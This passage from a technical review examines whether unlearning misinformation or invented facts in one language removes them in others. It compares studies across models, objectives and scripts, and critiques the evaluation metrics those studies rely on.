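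If one unlearning method runs for 50 steps and another for 500, the second may appear to transfer better between languages only because it ran longer. To prevent this, Skow and colleagues save the model at frequent intervals and compare methods at the point where each has removed the same amount in the unlearning languages. For the version saved at step $t$, they measure progress in an unlearning language as follows (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

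$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{p_{FT} - p_t}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Progress in a language is $1 - R$ for a question and answer in that language. The chosen version is the first saved one in which progress averages at least 95% over the unlearning languages and reaches at least 90% in each. The 90% minimum matters because an average can hide a language that lags behind. For example, progress of 100%, 100% and 86% averages just over 95%, but leaves 14% of the original access in the third language.

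Lu and Koehn limit how much a treatment can reduce answer quality, which makes treatments comparable in the damage they do but not in how much misinformation they remove. A treatment that performed poorly in other languages may have transferred badly, or it may have reached the damage limit before removing much in any language.

Progress depends on the probability of one particular wording, so equal progress does not guarantee equal answers. In one trial, Skow and colleagues unlearned facts from a Qwen3 model in English, Arabic and Chinese, and an AI judge checked the model's written answers in six languages. The model fully disclosed the fact in 34% of answers overall, and in 39% of answers in the three languages without forget data. If all six languages count equally, the rate in English, Arabic and Chinese must have been about 30%, even though the stopping rule required 95% progress in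 those languages. The reference would have guessed some of those answers too, but the trial shows that a probability can fall almost to its target while the model still discloses the fact.

### Judging a single answer

All these calculations depend on a score for each answer. The simplest is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the expected text. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then combines the share of the answer and the share of the expected text that this sequence covers. Suppose the expected text, which is the false claim, is "Inspectors found sawdust in the bread":

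| Model's answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Does it repeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found sawdust in the bread | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Inspectors found nothing in the bread | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Loaves contained wood shavings | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Die Prüfer fanden Sägemehl im Brot | 0 | 0 | Yes, in German |

Exact match and ROUGE-L miss both rewordings. ROUGE-L also gives a high score to the answer that corrects the claim. This error matters more for misinformation than for private data, because a good correction often repeats most of the words of the falsehood.

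Answer likelihood can be measured without generating text. The researcher feeds the expected answer to the model one token at a time and records the probability of each token given the correct preceding ones. The score is the geometric mean, $p(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $|a|$ its length in tokens. This detects a claim that the model is likely to generate but happened not to. However, the score can also be high when the claim is absent. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer are easy to predict from the question and each have a probability of 0.95, while the token for "sawdust" has a probability of 0.01. The score is still 0.60. A retrained reference would score about the same, so the false alarm appears in the raw score but not in $R$. Likelihood can also miss a leak, because a model may assign a low probability to the expected sentence and a high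 one to a paraphrase.

Embedding similarity converts two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the angle between the lists. Paraphrases score high, but being on the same topic also raises the score. Shao and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5 between the answers to their paired facts, such as the same kind of detail about two different hurricanes. Their retrained reference model scored 0.57 on facts it had never seen. A score of 0.5 after unlearning may therefore mean only that the model gave a plausible wrong answer. Embeddings also tend to place a statement close to its denial, so an answer that corrects the misinformation can be scored as if it repeated it.

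Entailment models are better at telling a claim from its denial. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Xiang and colleagues used a multilingual model to predict whether the expected and generated answers entail each other, which also works when the two are in different languages. But a scorer that requires entailment in both directions can miss a leak that adds detail. "Inspectors found sawdust and two dead mice" repeats the sawdust claim, but that claim does not entail that they found mice. The entailment model also compares the answers without the question, so "Yes, they did" in reply to a leading question would probably not count as a leak. Native speakers checked 50 of the model's judgements per language. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 6%, which is large compared with scores of 4 to 16.

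A general-purpose language model can act as the judge and take the question into account, but its accuracy may vary by language. If a judge catches 95% of leaks in German and 70% in Swahili, two languages that both leak in 40% of answers will appear to leak in 38% and 28%. For this reason, Shao and colleagues left the judge's scores out of their main comparison. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead translated every answer into English before GPT-4o-mini judged it. The scores then depend on the translator. If it renders an unusual word for sawdust as "flour", the judge will miss the leak, and if it turns a garbled answer into a fluent sentence, the judge may report a leak that no user would have noticed.

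TOFU's standard score, forget quality, compares whole models instead of single answers. For each question, it divides the probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. In a test on misinformation, the "correct" answer would be the planted claim. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned model and the retrained reference. Researchers commonly treat a p-value above 0.1 as a pass, meaning that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

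Passing the test is weak evidence when the forget set is small. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and with $n$ questions the gap must exceed roughly $1.22\sqrt{2/n}$ to bring the p-value below 0.1. This threshold is 0.09 for TOFU's 400-question forget set but 0.27 for the 40-question set, so with the smaller set an unlearned model can differ considerably from the reference and still pass.

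A failure is ambiguous because the test reacts to any difference from the reference. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report that gradient ascent reduced the general usefulness of a Llama 3 model to zero. Its p-value was about $10^{-22}$, compared with $10^{-15}$ before unlearning, so the model failed more clearly once it was useless than when it still knew the facts. After unlearning in English with a different method, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in Hindi's native script. Lizzo and Heck interpret this as continued access to the facts. It could also reflect damage to the model's Hindi, because the native script generally had lower usefulness scores as well as worse forget quality.

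Membership inference tests whether the forget-set text still looks like training text. A typical attack ranks texts by their loss, on the assumption that a model predicts familiar text better. The result is an AUC, the probability that a random training text ranks as more familiar than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the loss-based AUC was 0.97 before unlearning and 0.46 for the retrained reference. After NPO it was 0.20, so the forget-set text had become conspicuously unfamiliar, and an attacker who reversed the ranking would rank 80% of pairs correctly. Gradient ascent brought the AUC to 0.503, almost exactly chance, but it also cut the models' accuracy on a multilingual reading test from 81% to 56%. These attacks used only text in the unlearning language, so they would miss a claim that survived in another language.

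### Answers in the wrong language

A model can also retain a claim but state it in a language the scorer does not expect. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each, on topics such as religion, occupation and hobby. They trained models on the answers in five languages until recall was nearly perfect, then had the models unlearn some of the people in English only. The table shows how Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model, answered questions about the unlearned people after unlearning with gradient difference.

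| Question language | Exact match | Correct according to ChatGPT | Text in another language (N-Mix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| English | 0% | 43% | 100 |
| German | 0% | 43% | 100 |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 96 |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 100 |

ROUGE-L was also zero wherever exact match was. The model was answering almost everything in Chinese, and about half of its answers were still correct, but by either word-based score, unlearning in English appeared to have removed the facts completely from four languages. Hwang and colleagues created N-Mix, the score in the last column, to detect answers in the wrong language. It splits an answer into overlapping fragments of three to six words, identifies the language of each, and gives the percentage that are not in the language of the question.

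The scores for the facts the model was meant to keep gave reason to doubt exact match outside Chinese. They were also about zero, which would have meant that the model had lost everything, but ChatGPT graded at least 90% of those answers as correct.

All the forget-set scores are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the forget set contained only two people and 14 questions per language. The model could get some answers right by guessing, since gender had two possible values and religion three. But random guessing would get about 3 of 14 right, and the model averaged 7.

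Hwang and colleagues propose that gradient ascent lowers the probability of the English answer, and that a model with closely aligned languages can satisfy the objective by giving the same answer in Chinese. Other results fit this idea. Llama 3.1 switched mainly on English questions, and it switched to Spanish, the language closest to English in its internal representations. Llama 2, which has weaker abilities outside English, hardly switched. But the idea does not explain why Qwen2 also answered German, Korean and Russian questions in Chinese, because the objective never penalised answers in those languages. When the forget set covered all five languages, the switching almost disappeared, and the average N-Mix for Qwen2 fell from 79 to 0.4.

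### Scoring one claim across several languages

Separate scores for each language don't show whether the same claims survive in each. Suppose a developer unlearns 20 claims, and tests show that 10 are gone in English and 10 are gone in German. The scores would be the same whether those are the same 10 claims, which users then can't get in either language, or two sets with no overlap, in which case users can still get all 20 by asking in the right language.

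The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) from *Knowledge Beyond Language* distinguishes them. For a base language $l_1$ and a comparison language $l_2$, it takes the claims that the model no longer gives in $l_1$ and calculates the share that it still gives in $l_2$. Write $G(l_1)$ for the set of claims gone in $l_1$, and let $\text{SE}_{i,l}$ be 1 if the judge finds claim $i$ in the answer in language $l$, and 0 otherwise. Then:

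$$\text{ps}(l_1,l_2) = \frac{1}{|G(l_1)|}\sum_{i \in G(l_1)} \text{SE}_{i,l_2}$$

KPS is the average of this share over all comparison languages. In the two-language example, it is 0 if the same 10 claims are gone in both languages and 1 if the languages have no missing claims in common.

Hwang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 3,800 invented facts in each of eight languages, then used NPO to unlearn some of the facts in all eight. KPS averaged 0.15 across those languages when they unlearned 1% of the facts and 0.37 when they unlearned 3%. At 3%, more than a third of the facts that seemed to be gone in one language remained available in another, even though the forget set included both languages. In Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had not used for training or unlearning, the averages were 0.10 and 0.12.

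Another limitation of KPS is that it treats any claim the model does not give in $l_1$ as forgotten, even if the model could never express it in that language. A model that learned a claim well in English and badly in Tamil would have a high KPS from Tamil before any unlearning. The formula also has no term for a retrained reference model, so it counts lucky guesses as persistence. Computing KPS for the fine-tuned model and a reference model as well would show how much of the score came from unlearning.

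The companion measure, the Knowledge Separability Score (KSS), tests whether unlearning affected the right facts. Each fact $i$ first receives a forgetting score, which is the share of the languages $L$ in which the model no longer gives it:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\text{SE}_{i,l}$$

(A second version replaces the judge's verdict with answer likelihood.) KSS-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fact from the forget set has a higher $S_i$ than a randomly chosen fact from the retain set, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means unlearning did not distinguish between the two sets. For example, if two facts in the forget set score 1.0 and 0.5, and four in the retain set score 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, the fact from the forget set scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs, so KSS-ROC is 0.875.

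KSS-ROC can look good even when a model has lost many facts it should have kept. Unlearning 1% of 3,800 facts means forgetting 38 and keeping 3,762. Suppose 188 of the facts to keep score as more thoroughly forgotten than all 38 facts to forget. KSS-ROC would still be 0.95, although 188 of the 226 most thoroughly forgotten facts would be ones the model should have kept. KSS-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, captures this by measuring how much of the top of such a list belongs to the forget set. In the likelihood version, gradient difference and a method that deletes parts of the network both had a KSS-ROC of 0.91 in the eight training languages, but their KSS-PR scores were 0.46 and 0.12, respectively.

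Neither version of KSS measures how often a claim still appears. If a model states each fact it was meant to forget in 70% of the languages and each fact it was meant to keep in 90%, both versions give a perfect 1.0, because they depend only on the order of the scores. A developer trying to stop a rumour would also need the 70% figure.

### Translation errors

Comparisons between languages assume that the translated questions ask for the same fact. Shao and colleagues give the example of a translation that turns "which city" into "where". A model that retains the fact that an event took place in Paris might then answer "France", and a scorer that accepts only "Paris" would count the fact as forgotten. To limit such errors, they gave the translation model a structured record of each fact along with the English question, to indicate what kind of answer the question required.

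They then checked the results by back-translation, in which a model translated each question back into English without seeing the original and a separate step compared the two English versions. A second model reviewed every translation, and people audited samples of 100 accepted questions in 20 rounds. For *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues repeated translation, back-translation and revision until a human annotator confirmed that the English versions meant the same thing.

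Back-translation can hide an error by reversing it. If a translator renders the English "billion" as the German "Billion", which means a thousand times as much, translating it back may well restore "billion". An annotator who reads only the English would see nothing wrong, so it helps to have bilingual reviewers compare the two languages directly. For the dataset that Lizzo and Heck used, such reviewers examined 400 examples per language and accepted 99% in Italian, 96.5% in native-script Hindi, 95.5% in Chinese characters and 93% in romanised Chinese. These error rates are too small to explain a claim that survives in half of the answers in one language, but they are about as large as many of the changes that Xiang and colleagues measured outside the learning language.

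Even a correct translation can affect the result. In both of their studies, Hwang and colleagues left people's names in English in every language, so that the model would link each name to the same person. A name is then spelled identically in Russian and English questions, which may help a claim, or its removal, carry over between languages. In Russian and Chinese reports of a real rumour, the name would usually appear in the language's own script.

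## Which pairs of languages leave a claim accessible

Lu and Koehn reported averages over groups of languages, so a developer can't use their results to predict whether unlearning in English will remove a claim for Turkish users. Four later studies tested individual pairs of languages, unlearning in one and asking questions in the other. They mostly used facts about invented authors or recent events instead of misinformation, and their results differ on how far forgetting spreads. Much of the difference comes from how many languages the model learned the facts in and how strong the unlearning was.

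### Facts learned in one language

Xiang and colleagues chose five languages that separate the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both script and family (Indo-European) with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. For each language, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on all the TOFU authors in only that language. They then used preference training towards "I don't know" to unlearn two authors, and repeated this step with five different selections of authors.

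The table shows how the scores changed when the question was in the learning language, with a 95% confidence interval for each change. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Learning and question language | Score before | Unlearning in English | in Chinese | in German | in Russian | in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 ± 3 | −7 ± 9 | −17 ± 7 | −13 ± 6 | −16 ± 13 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 ± 7 | −77 ± 2 | +2 ± 6 | +2 ± 6 | +6 ± 5 |
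| German | 90 | −41 ± 8 | −3 ± 3 | −86 ± 2 | −10 ± 2 | −8 ± 9 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 ± 3 | −6 ± 3 | −11 ± 3 | −90 ± 7 | −3 ± 1 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 ± 8 | −17 ± 6 | −29 ± 1 | −16 ± 4 | −95 ± 1 |

Unlearning facts in the language the model learned them in removed nearly all of them, as the diagonal shows. The English column shows what happens when a developer does not know which language that was and unlearns in English. The score fell by 55 points for facts learned in Turkish, 41 for German and only 10 for Russian, and it did not fall at all for Chinese. Even the Turkish model still scored 44.

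The Turkish and Chinese results are far apart, but Russian and Chinese may hardly differ. Their intervals allow a true fall as small as 7 points for Russian and as large as 7 points for Chinese. The intervals account only for the choice of authors, not for variation between training runs, because each learning language had only one trained model.

The full experiment has another 100 results, for questions in languages other than the learning language. These are much harder to interpret because the models scored so low on such questions before unlearning. For example, the model that had learned in German scored 16 on English questions, and unlearning in English lowered this by 13, which was most of the score. Its score on German questions fell by 41 points, but more than half of it remained.

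Unlearning in a language can change a model's answers in other languages even when the model scores low in that language. The Turkish model scored only 11 on English questions, yet unlearning in English had a large effect on its Turkish answers. A developer whose model rarely states a rumour in English could therefore use an English forget set to weaken the rumour in other languages.

### Facts learned in several languages

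A rumour that has spread internationally will appear in the training text in several languages. Xiang and colleagues imitated this by training additional Qwen models on the same facts in three to five languages. The effect of unlearning in English hardly depended on which languages were in the mixture. In every model that had learned the facts in the language of the question, unlearning in English lowered scores by 49 to 55 points in Turkish, 37 to 49 in German, 4 to 19 in Russian and 0 to 10 in Chinese.

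When models unlearned the facts in another language, the mixture affected how far the English score fell for some of those languages. The next table gives these falls. All the models had learned the facts in English, and each range covers three models.

| Unlearning language | Fall if the model had not also learned the facts in that language | Fall if it had |
|---|---|---|
| German | 15–24 | 38–47 |
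| Turkish | 7–16 | 32–43 |
| Russian | 13–21 | 9–14 |
| Chinese | 7–11 | 10–15 |

A German or Turkish forget set affected English answers at least twice as much when the model had also been trained on the facts in that language. A Russian or Chinese forget set had a small effect either way. One possible reason is that a model trained on the same fact in two languages with a common alphabet stores more of it in shared parameters. Xiang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some individual intervals are as wide as ±16.

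They also repeated part of the experiment on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and with two other objectives, gradient ascent and NPO. They don't name the model they used with those two objectives, but its starting scores are identical to Gemma's. The table shows how many points scores fell after unlearning in English, for questions in the learning language.

| Learning language | Qwen, preference training | Gemma, preference training | Gemma, gradient ascent | Gemma, NPO |
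|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 41 | 79 | 85 | 54 |
| Turkish | 55 | 83 | 79 | 60 |
| Russian | 10 | 60 | 72 | 56 |
| Chinese | 0 | 42 | 79 | 54 |

English unlearning therefore has no effect on facts learned in Chinese only in Qwen. In Gemma, gradient ascent in English lowered the Chinese score by 79 points, while gradient ascent in Chinese lowered it by 40. English was the most effective unlearning language after the learning language in almost every comparison, which supports Xiang and colleagues' description of the patterns as broadly consistent across models and objectives. However, the ranking of Turkish, German, Russian and Chinese was not consistent. Each Gemma figure comes from one run with two authors, so differences of a few points mean little.

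### Ten languages and six methods

For their benchmark CLLPU, Shao and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct every fact in ten languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. Unlearning therefore had knowledge to remove in every language. The main test has 500 facts to forget, from 50 topics, and 500 similar facts to keep. Each fact has one main question, used in training, and three rewordings that appear only in the tests.

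They then unlearned the facts in one language at a time with six methods. Four were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO. The other two, BalDRO-NPO and BalDRO-SimNPO, change how the loss is averaged. If $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_B$ are the losses on a batch of $B$ forget-set answers, BalDRO replaces their mean with:

$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\ell_i/\beta}\right)$$

The exponential gives more weight to high losses, which come from the answers the model has forgotten least. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens this effect.

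The next table gives the average ROUGE-L (word overlap) scores.

| Model | Facts to forget, unlearning language | Facts to forget, other nine | Facts to keep, unlearning language | Facts to keep, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retrained reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
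| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

NPO preserved the facts to keep almost perfectly in the unlearning language, but in the other nine languages their score fell by 0.37, compared with 0.65 for the facts to forget. More than half of the apparent transfer of unlearning to those languages was therefore a loss that also affected the facts to keep. A likely reason is that the retain set was only in the unlearning language, so the objective did not protect those facts in any other.

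Language pairs also differ widely, which the averages do not show. English answers still scored 0.519 after unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali, but Bengali answers scored only 0.009 after the same method was applied in English. If the English scores before unlearning and in the reference were close to the ten-language averages, unlearning in Bengali left about 56% of the access to the facts in English.

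The other figure, 0.009, is far below what a model that never saw the facts would score, so it probably reflects damage to the model. In a separate test of the models unlearned in English, with a language model judging the answers, gradient difference reduced accuracy on the facts to keep from 83% to 49% in English and from 77% to 26% in the other languages. Shao and colleagues also chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each unlearning language, based on scores in that language. The Bengali and English runs may therefore have differed in strength as well as in language, and each is a single run.

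Similar caution applies to transfer from Arabic, which looks weak only in comparison with runs that destroyed the models' answers. After gradient ascent in English or Japanese, scores on the facts to forget were close to zero in every language. After gradient ascent in Arabic, the average in the other nine languages was 0.221, and this run accounts for about half of the method's overall average. But the reference scored 0.208, so on average the facts were about as inaccessible as if the model had never learned them.

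### Confining removal to one language

Shao and colleagues also tested the opposite goal, removing facts in only one language. A developer might want this if, for example, a court order covered only one country. The researchers assigned each of 30 topics to a language on legal, cultural or similar grounds. One topic to forget was the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics, which they matched with the closing ceremony as a topic to keep.

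None of the six methods confined the forgetting to the language used for unlearning. Scores on questions about the chosen facts in the other nine languages were meant to stay unchanged, but they fell from 0.81 to between 0.10 (NPO) and 0.18 (gradient difference). Unlearning could also severely damage facts that should have survived in every language. After NPO in Arabic, those facts scored 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. Unlearning in Arabic can therefore have large effects on other languages, even though its effect looked weak under gradient ascent.

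The failure is better evidence of how the methods behave by default than of what is possible. The forget and retain sets were again only in the unlearning language, so nothing in the objective rewarded a model for keeping the facts in other languages. A fairer attempt would add the same facts in the other languages to the retain set.

### When most of the claim stays

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found almost the reverse. They taught Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere, the TOFU authors in ten languages and then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. They measured the probability of the expected answer. The table gives the residual access that these probabilities imply after unlearning in English:

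| Question language | Family | Script | Gradient difference | With penalty on changed predictions | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | −10% | −10% | 18% |
| French | Indo-European | Latin | 16% | 3% | 67% |
| Indonesian | Austronesian | Latin | 23% | 11% | 77% |
| Korean | Koreanic | Korean | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 45% | 33% | 83% |
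| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | 56% | 47% | 87% |
| Hebrew | Afro-Asiatic | Hebrew | 62% | 51% | 86% |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | 65% | 54% | 90% |
| Farsi | Indo-European | Arabic | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| Hindi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 82% | 72% | 97% |

The order of the languages is nearly the same for all three methods. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that the full grids for the three methods also correlate strongly, between 0.77 and 0.92. They say the effect of NPO spreads minimally to other languages, but NPO also left 18% of the access in English. The higher access it left in other languages may therefore reflect weaker unlearning.

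Gradient difference left most of the access intact in five of the nine other languages in this experiment, whereas in CLLPU it pushed the average below the reference. The two experiments used different models and scores, and they also differ in scale. Shao and colleagues made their model forget 500 of 1,000 facts, while Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues removed 40 of 4,000. Scores on the facts the models were meant to keep suggest that the strength of the unlearning matters most. After English unlearning, Aya gave these facts a probability between 0.83 and 0.92 in the other languages, close to the original values, while Llama 3.1 lost most of them.

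The direction of transfer also depends on the method. With the penalty on changed predictions, unlearning in Russian reduced the English probability to 20% of its original value, while unlearning in English reduced the Russian probability only to 38%. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues cite this as evidence of asymmetry, but the gap is much smaller under plain gradient difference (46% and 50%) and NPO (about 85% for both). They also describe the effect of Arabic unlearning on Farsi as marginal, but their full results with the penalty show a fall from 0.91 to 0.41.

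### Stereotypes

One test in the same study used content from the model's original training. SeeGULL is a collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions, such as where a wealthy person comes from. The choices were the stereotyped nationality, three other nationalities and "Unknown". They trained Aya away from the stereotyped answer and towards "Unknown", with an extra term to preserve its predictions on general questions.

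After this training in English, Aya gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. Training in other languages often had similar effects, and Japanese answers shifted strongly towards "Unknown" whatever the training language.

Stereotypes may be more widely shared between languages than isolated facts, which would explain the contrast with the invented authors. The test format might also explain it, because "Unknown" was the desired answer to every question, so a model that had only learned to choose "Unknown" would score as well as one that had lost the stereotype. Adding questions for which "Unknown" is wrong would distinguish the two models. Perplexity on ordinary Japanese text also rose noticeably, so part of the Japanese result may come from damage to the model's general handling of Japanese.

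### Script and family

Xiang and colleagues argue that a shared language family and a shared script both strengthen transfer, and that transfer is strongest between languages that share both. Their results support only the claim about script. In Qwen, unlearning in English lowered scores by an average of 48 points for German and Turkish, which use Latin script, and by an average of 5 for Russian and Chinese, which don't. The two Indo-European languages, German and Russian, lost an average of 26 points, while Turkish and Chinese lost 28. Turkish, which shares only its script with English, lost more than German, which shares both script and family.

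The results for Aya show the same pattern. English, French and Indonesian all use Latin script, though Indonesian is unrelated to the other two. After unlearning with gradient difference in one of these languages, the probability of the removed answers in the other two averaged 0.29, compared with 0.62 across the remaining 84 pairs of different languages. After unlearning in English, the model retained more of the removed facts in Hindi and Farsi than in any other language, even though both are related to English.

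Arabic allows a more direct comparison of script and language family, since it shares a script with Farsi and a language family with Hebrew. The average probability over both directions was 0.47 for Arabic and Farsi, and 0.58 for Arabic and Hebrew. But Farsi has also borrowed many Arabic words, which could have the same effect as a shared script.

Script may matter because the names of TOFU's fictitious authors are usually spelled the same or nearly the same in English, German and Turkish, but not in Russian or Chinese. After English unlearning, the advantage of Latin script was 43 points in Qwen and 30 in Gemma with preference training, but only about 7 with gradient ascent and 2 with NPO.

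Lizzo and Heck ran a cleaner test by keeping the language the same and changing only the script, using Hindi and Chinese in both their native scripts and Latin letters. They used their UNLEARN method, which finds the weight changes that encode a set of facts, sets aside the part shared with related knowledge and subtracts the rest from the model. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 and Aya 23 both failed the TOFU test in native-script Hindi and passed it in romanised Hindi. Aya 23 also failed it in Chinese characters and passed it in romanised Chinese.

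These results look like strong evidence for script, but a p-value does not measure how much a model has forgotten. The gap between the unlearned model's scores and the reference's is more informative. With $n$ questions, a p-value of $p$ corresponds roughly to a gap of:

$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}}$$

Lizzo and Heck used the 400-question forget set, for which the threshold is about 0.09. Converting their results for Llama 3 gives:

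| Unlearning language | Question language | p-value after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hindi, native script | 0.040 (fail) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| English | Hindi, Latin letters | 0.17 (pass) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Hindi, native script | English | 0.0017 (fail) | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Hindi, native script | Italian | 0.0000009 (fail) | 0.31 | 0.19 |

English unlearning closed about two-thirds of the gap in both scripts, and the passing and failing results differ by only 0.02. For Aya 23, the gaps in the two scripts are the same to two decimal places, in both Chinese and Hindi. These results are therefore little evidence that script is a cause. The evidence for a difference in direction is stronger, because unlearning in native-script Hindi left a clearly larger gap in Italian.

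We can conclude little from the Chinese results for Mixtral, the third model in the study. Its usefulness score in Chinese characters was only 0.05 before unlearning, and it failed the test in that script even after unlearning in the same script.

### Grammar

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues compared their grid with three measures of distance between languages from URIEL, a database of linguistic features. The more two languages differed in grammar, the more probable the removed answers were, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlation was weaker for differences in which speech sounds the languages have (0.22 to 0.30) and in how they combine and use sounds (0.12 to 0.17).

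Even the strongest of these correlations is weak. Grammar accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation (the square of the correlation). The reported significance is also too high, because the 90 results come from only ten languages, each of which appears in 18 of them. The comparison also leaves out script. The three languages in Latin script have similar word order, so what looks like an effect of grammar may be an effect of script.

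Some evidence for grammar does not have this problem. Hindi, Farsi, Japanese and Korean are the only languages in this study that normally place the verb at the end of the sentence, and they use four different scripts. After unlearning in Hindi with gradient difference, the removed answers had their lowest probabilities in Japanese (0.56), Farsi and Korean (both 0.63), compared with 0.69 to 0.82 in the other six languages. For questions in Hindi, unlearning in Farsi, Japanese and Korean was again the most effective, apart from unlearning in Hindi itself. Japanese and Korean also affected each other strongly, with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.34, although linguists usually place them in separate families.

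Korean is also the main exception. English and Korean affected each other about as much as English and French did, even though they differ in family, script and word order.

### Amount of training text

Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning transfers more strongly from languages with more training text, because models process much of their content in an internal form close to a dominant language. English fits this idea in Qwen, where unlearning in English affected German and Turkish much more than unlearning in those languages affected English. Chinese does not fit, although the researchers also class it as a language with much training text. Unlearning in Chinese lowered the scores for facts learned in the other four languages by an average of 8 points, compared with 9 for Russian, 14 for German and 27 for English.

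The results for Aya are similar. With gradient difference, the removed answers had an average probability in the other nine languages of 0.51 after unlearning in English, 0.53 after French, 0.54 after Indonesian, 0.66 after Japanese and 0.68 after Arabic. Japanese and Arabic are in the same top class as English for available text, while Indonesian is in the study's lowest class. With the penalty on changed predictions, unlearning in Indonesian even transferred more than unlearning in English.

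The overall amount of text in a language therefore explains little, although English has a special position in several of these models. The results also make Lu and Koehn's division into high-resource and low-resource languages less reliable as a guide to where a claim will survive.

### The weight of each cause

Unlearning has the largest and most reliable effect when it is done in the language in which the model learned the claim. In all five Qwen models that had learned in a single language, unlearning in that language removed at least 77 points, while unlearning in any other language removed at most 55. In Gemma, the learning language was also the most effective choice with preference training and NPO, but not always with gradient ascent. Lu and Koehn also found that many of the planted claims remained when the forget set did not include the learning language.

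Among the other causes, a shared script has the best support, but it had little apparent effect under two of the three objectives in Gemma. Grammar has a smaller effect, mainly among the verb-final languages. Family has almost none once script is taken into account. Among languages other than English, the amount of training text does not predict which ones leave the claim accessible. These rankings rest on few languages, and each language combines one script, one family and one grammar. For example, Turkish is the only language in the Qwen experiment that shares a script but not a family with English, so any other peculiarity of Turkish would look like an effect of script.

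For developers, comparing the properties of two languages is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. French and Korean have very different properties, but unlearning in English in Aya left similar amounts of misinformation in both.

### Whether reinforcement recurs

Lu and Koehn found that some treatments made planted claims more frequent, by up to 117% on average in a group of languages. The later grids can show whether this happens with other models and objectives, but only where a claim starts low enough to rise. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found no pair in which any of their three methods raised the probability above its original value, but the original values were between 0.90 and 0.98, so there was almost no room for a rise. The averages in Shao and colleagues' experiments also started high and fell sharply.

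The single-language experiments by Xiang and colleagues are more informative, because their models rarely gave the facts outside the learning language. In the Qwen runs, which they repeated with five selections of authors, the largest rise was 6 ± 5 points. It was the only one of 125 changes clearly above zero, and chance alone would produce about three such results.

The Qwen models that had learned in several languages show a few more small rises. In the one that had learned in English, Chinese and Russian, unlearning in German raised the Turkish score from 7 to 12, a rise of 5 ± 3 points, or about 70%. But the facts it was meant to keep scored 13 in Turkish before unlearning and 12 after, so 12 may just be the normal level for this model.

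Scores rose much more in Gemma. In the model that had learned in Turkish, preference training in Russian raised the score on German questions from 18 to 48. In the model that had learned in Russian, NPO in German raised the score on English questions from 24 to 54. The largest rise with gradient ascent was from 15 to 44. Across the three objectives, 47 of the 300 results on questions in languages other than the learning language rose by at least 10 points, 24 of them with NPO. Only one of the 47 followed unlearning in English. On questions in the learning language, no score rose by more than 2 points.

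As in Lu and Koehn's results, the rises occurred mainly where the content had been rare. They also occurred with objectives that Lu and Koehn did not use for their main results. But each rise comes from one run with two authors and 40 questions. Many of the 47 rises also share a starting score, so one unusually low measurement before unlearning could produce several of them. The much smaller changes in Qwen could mean that repetition averages out such accidents, or that Gemma behaves differently.

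A mismatch between the languages of the forget and retain sets may explain some of Lu and Koehn's results. It cannot have caused the rises in Gemma, if those are genuine, because Xiang and colleagues used the same language for both sets.

The other possible cause of the rises that Lu and Koehn reported is a shift towards answering in the learning language. This remains plausible, since telling Qwen to answer in that language raised its scores by 5 to 61 points.

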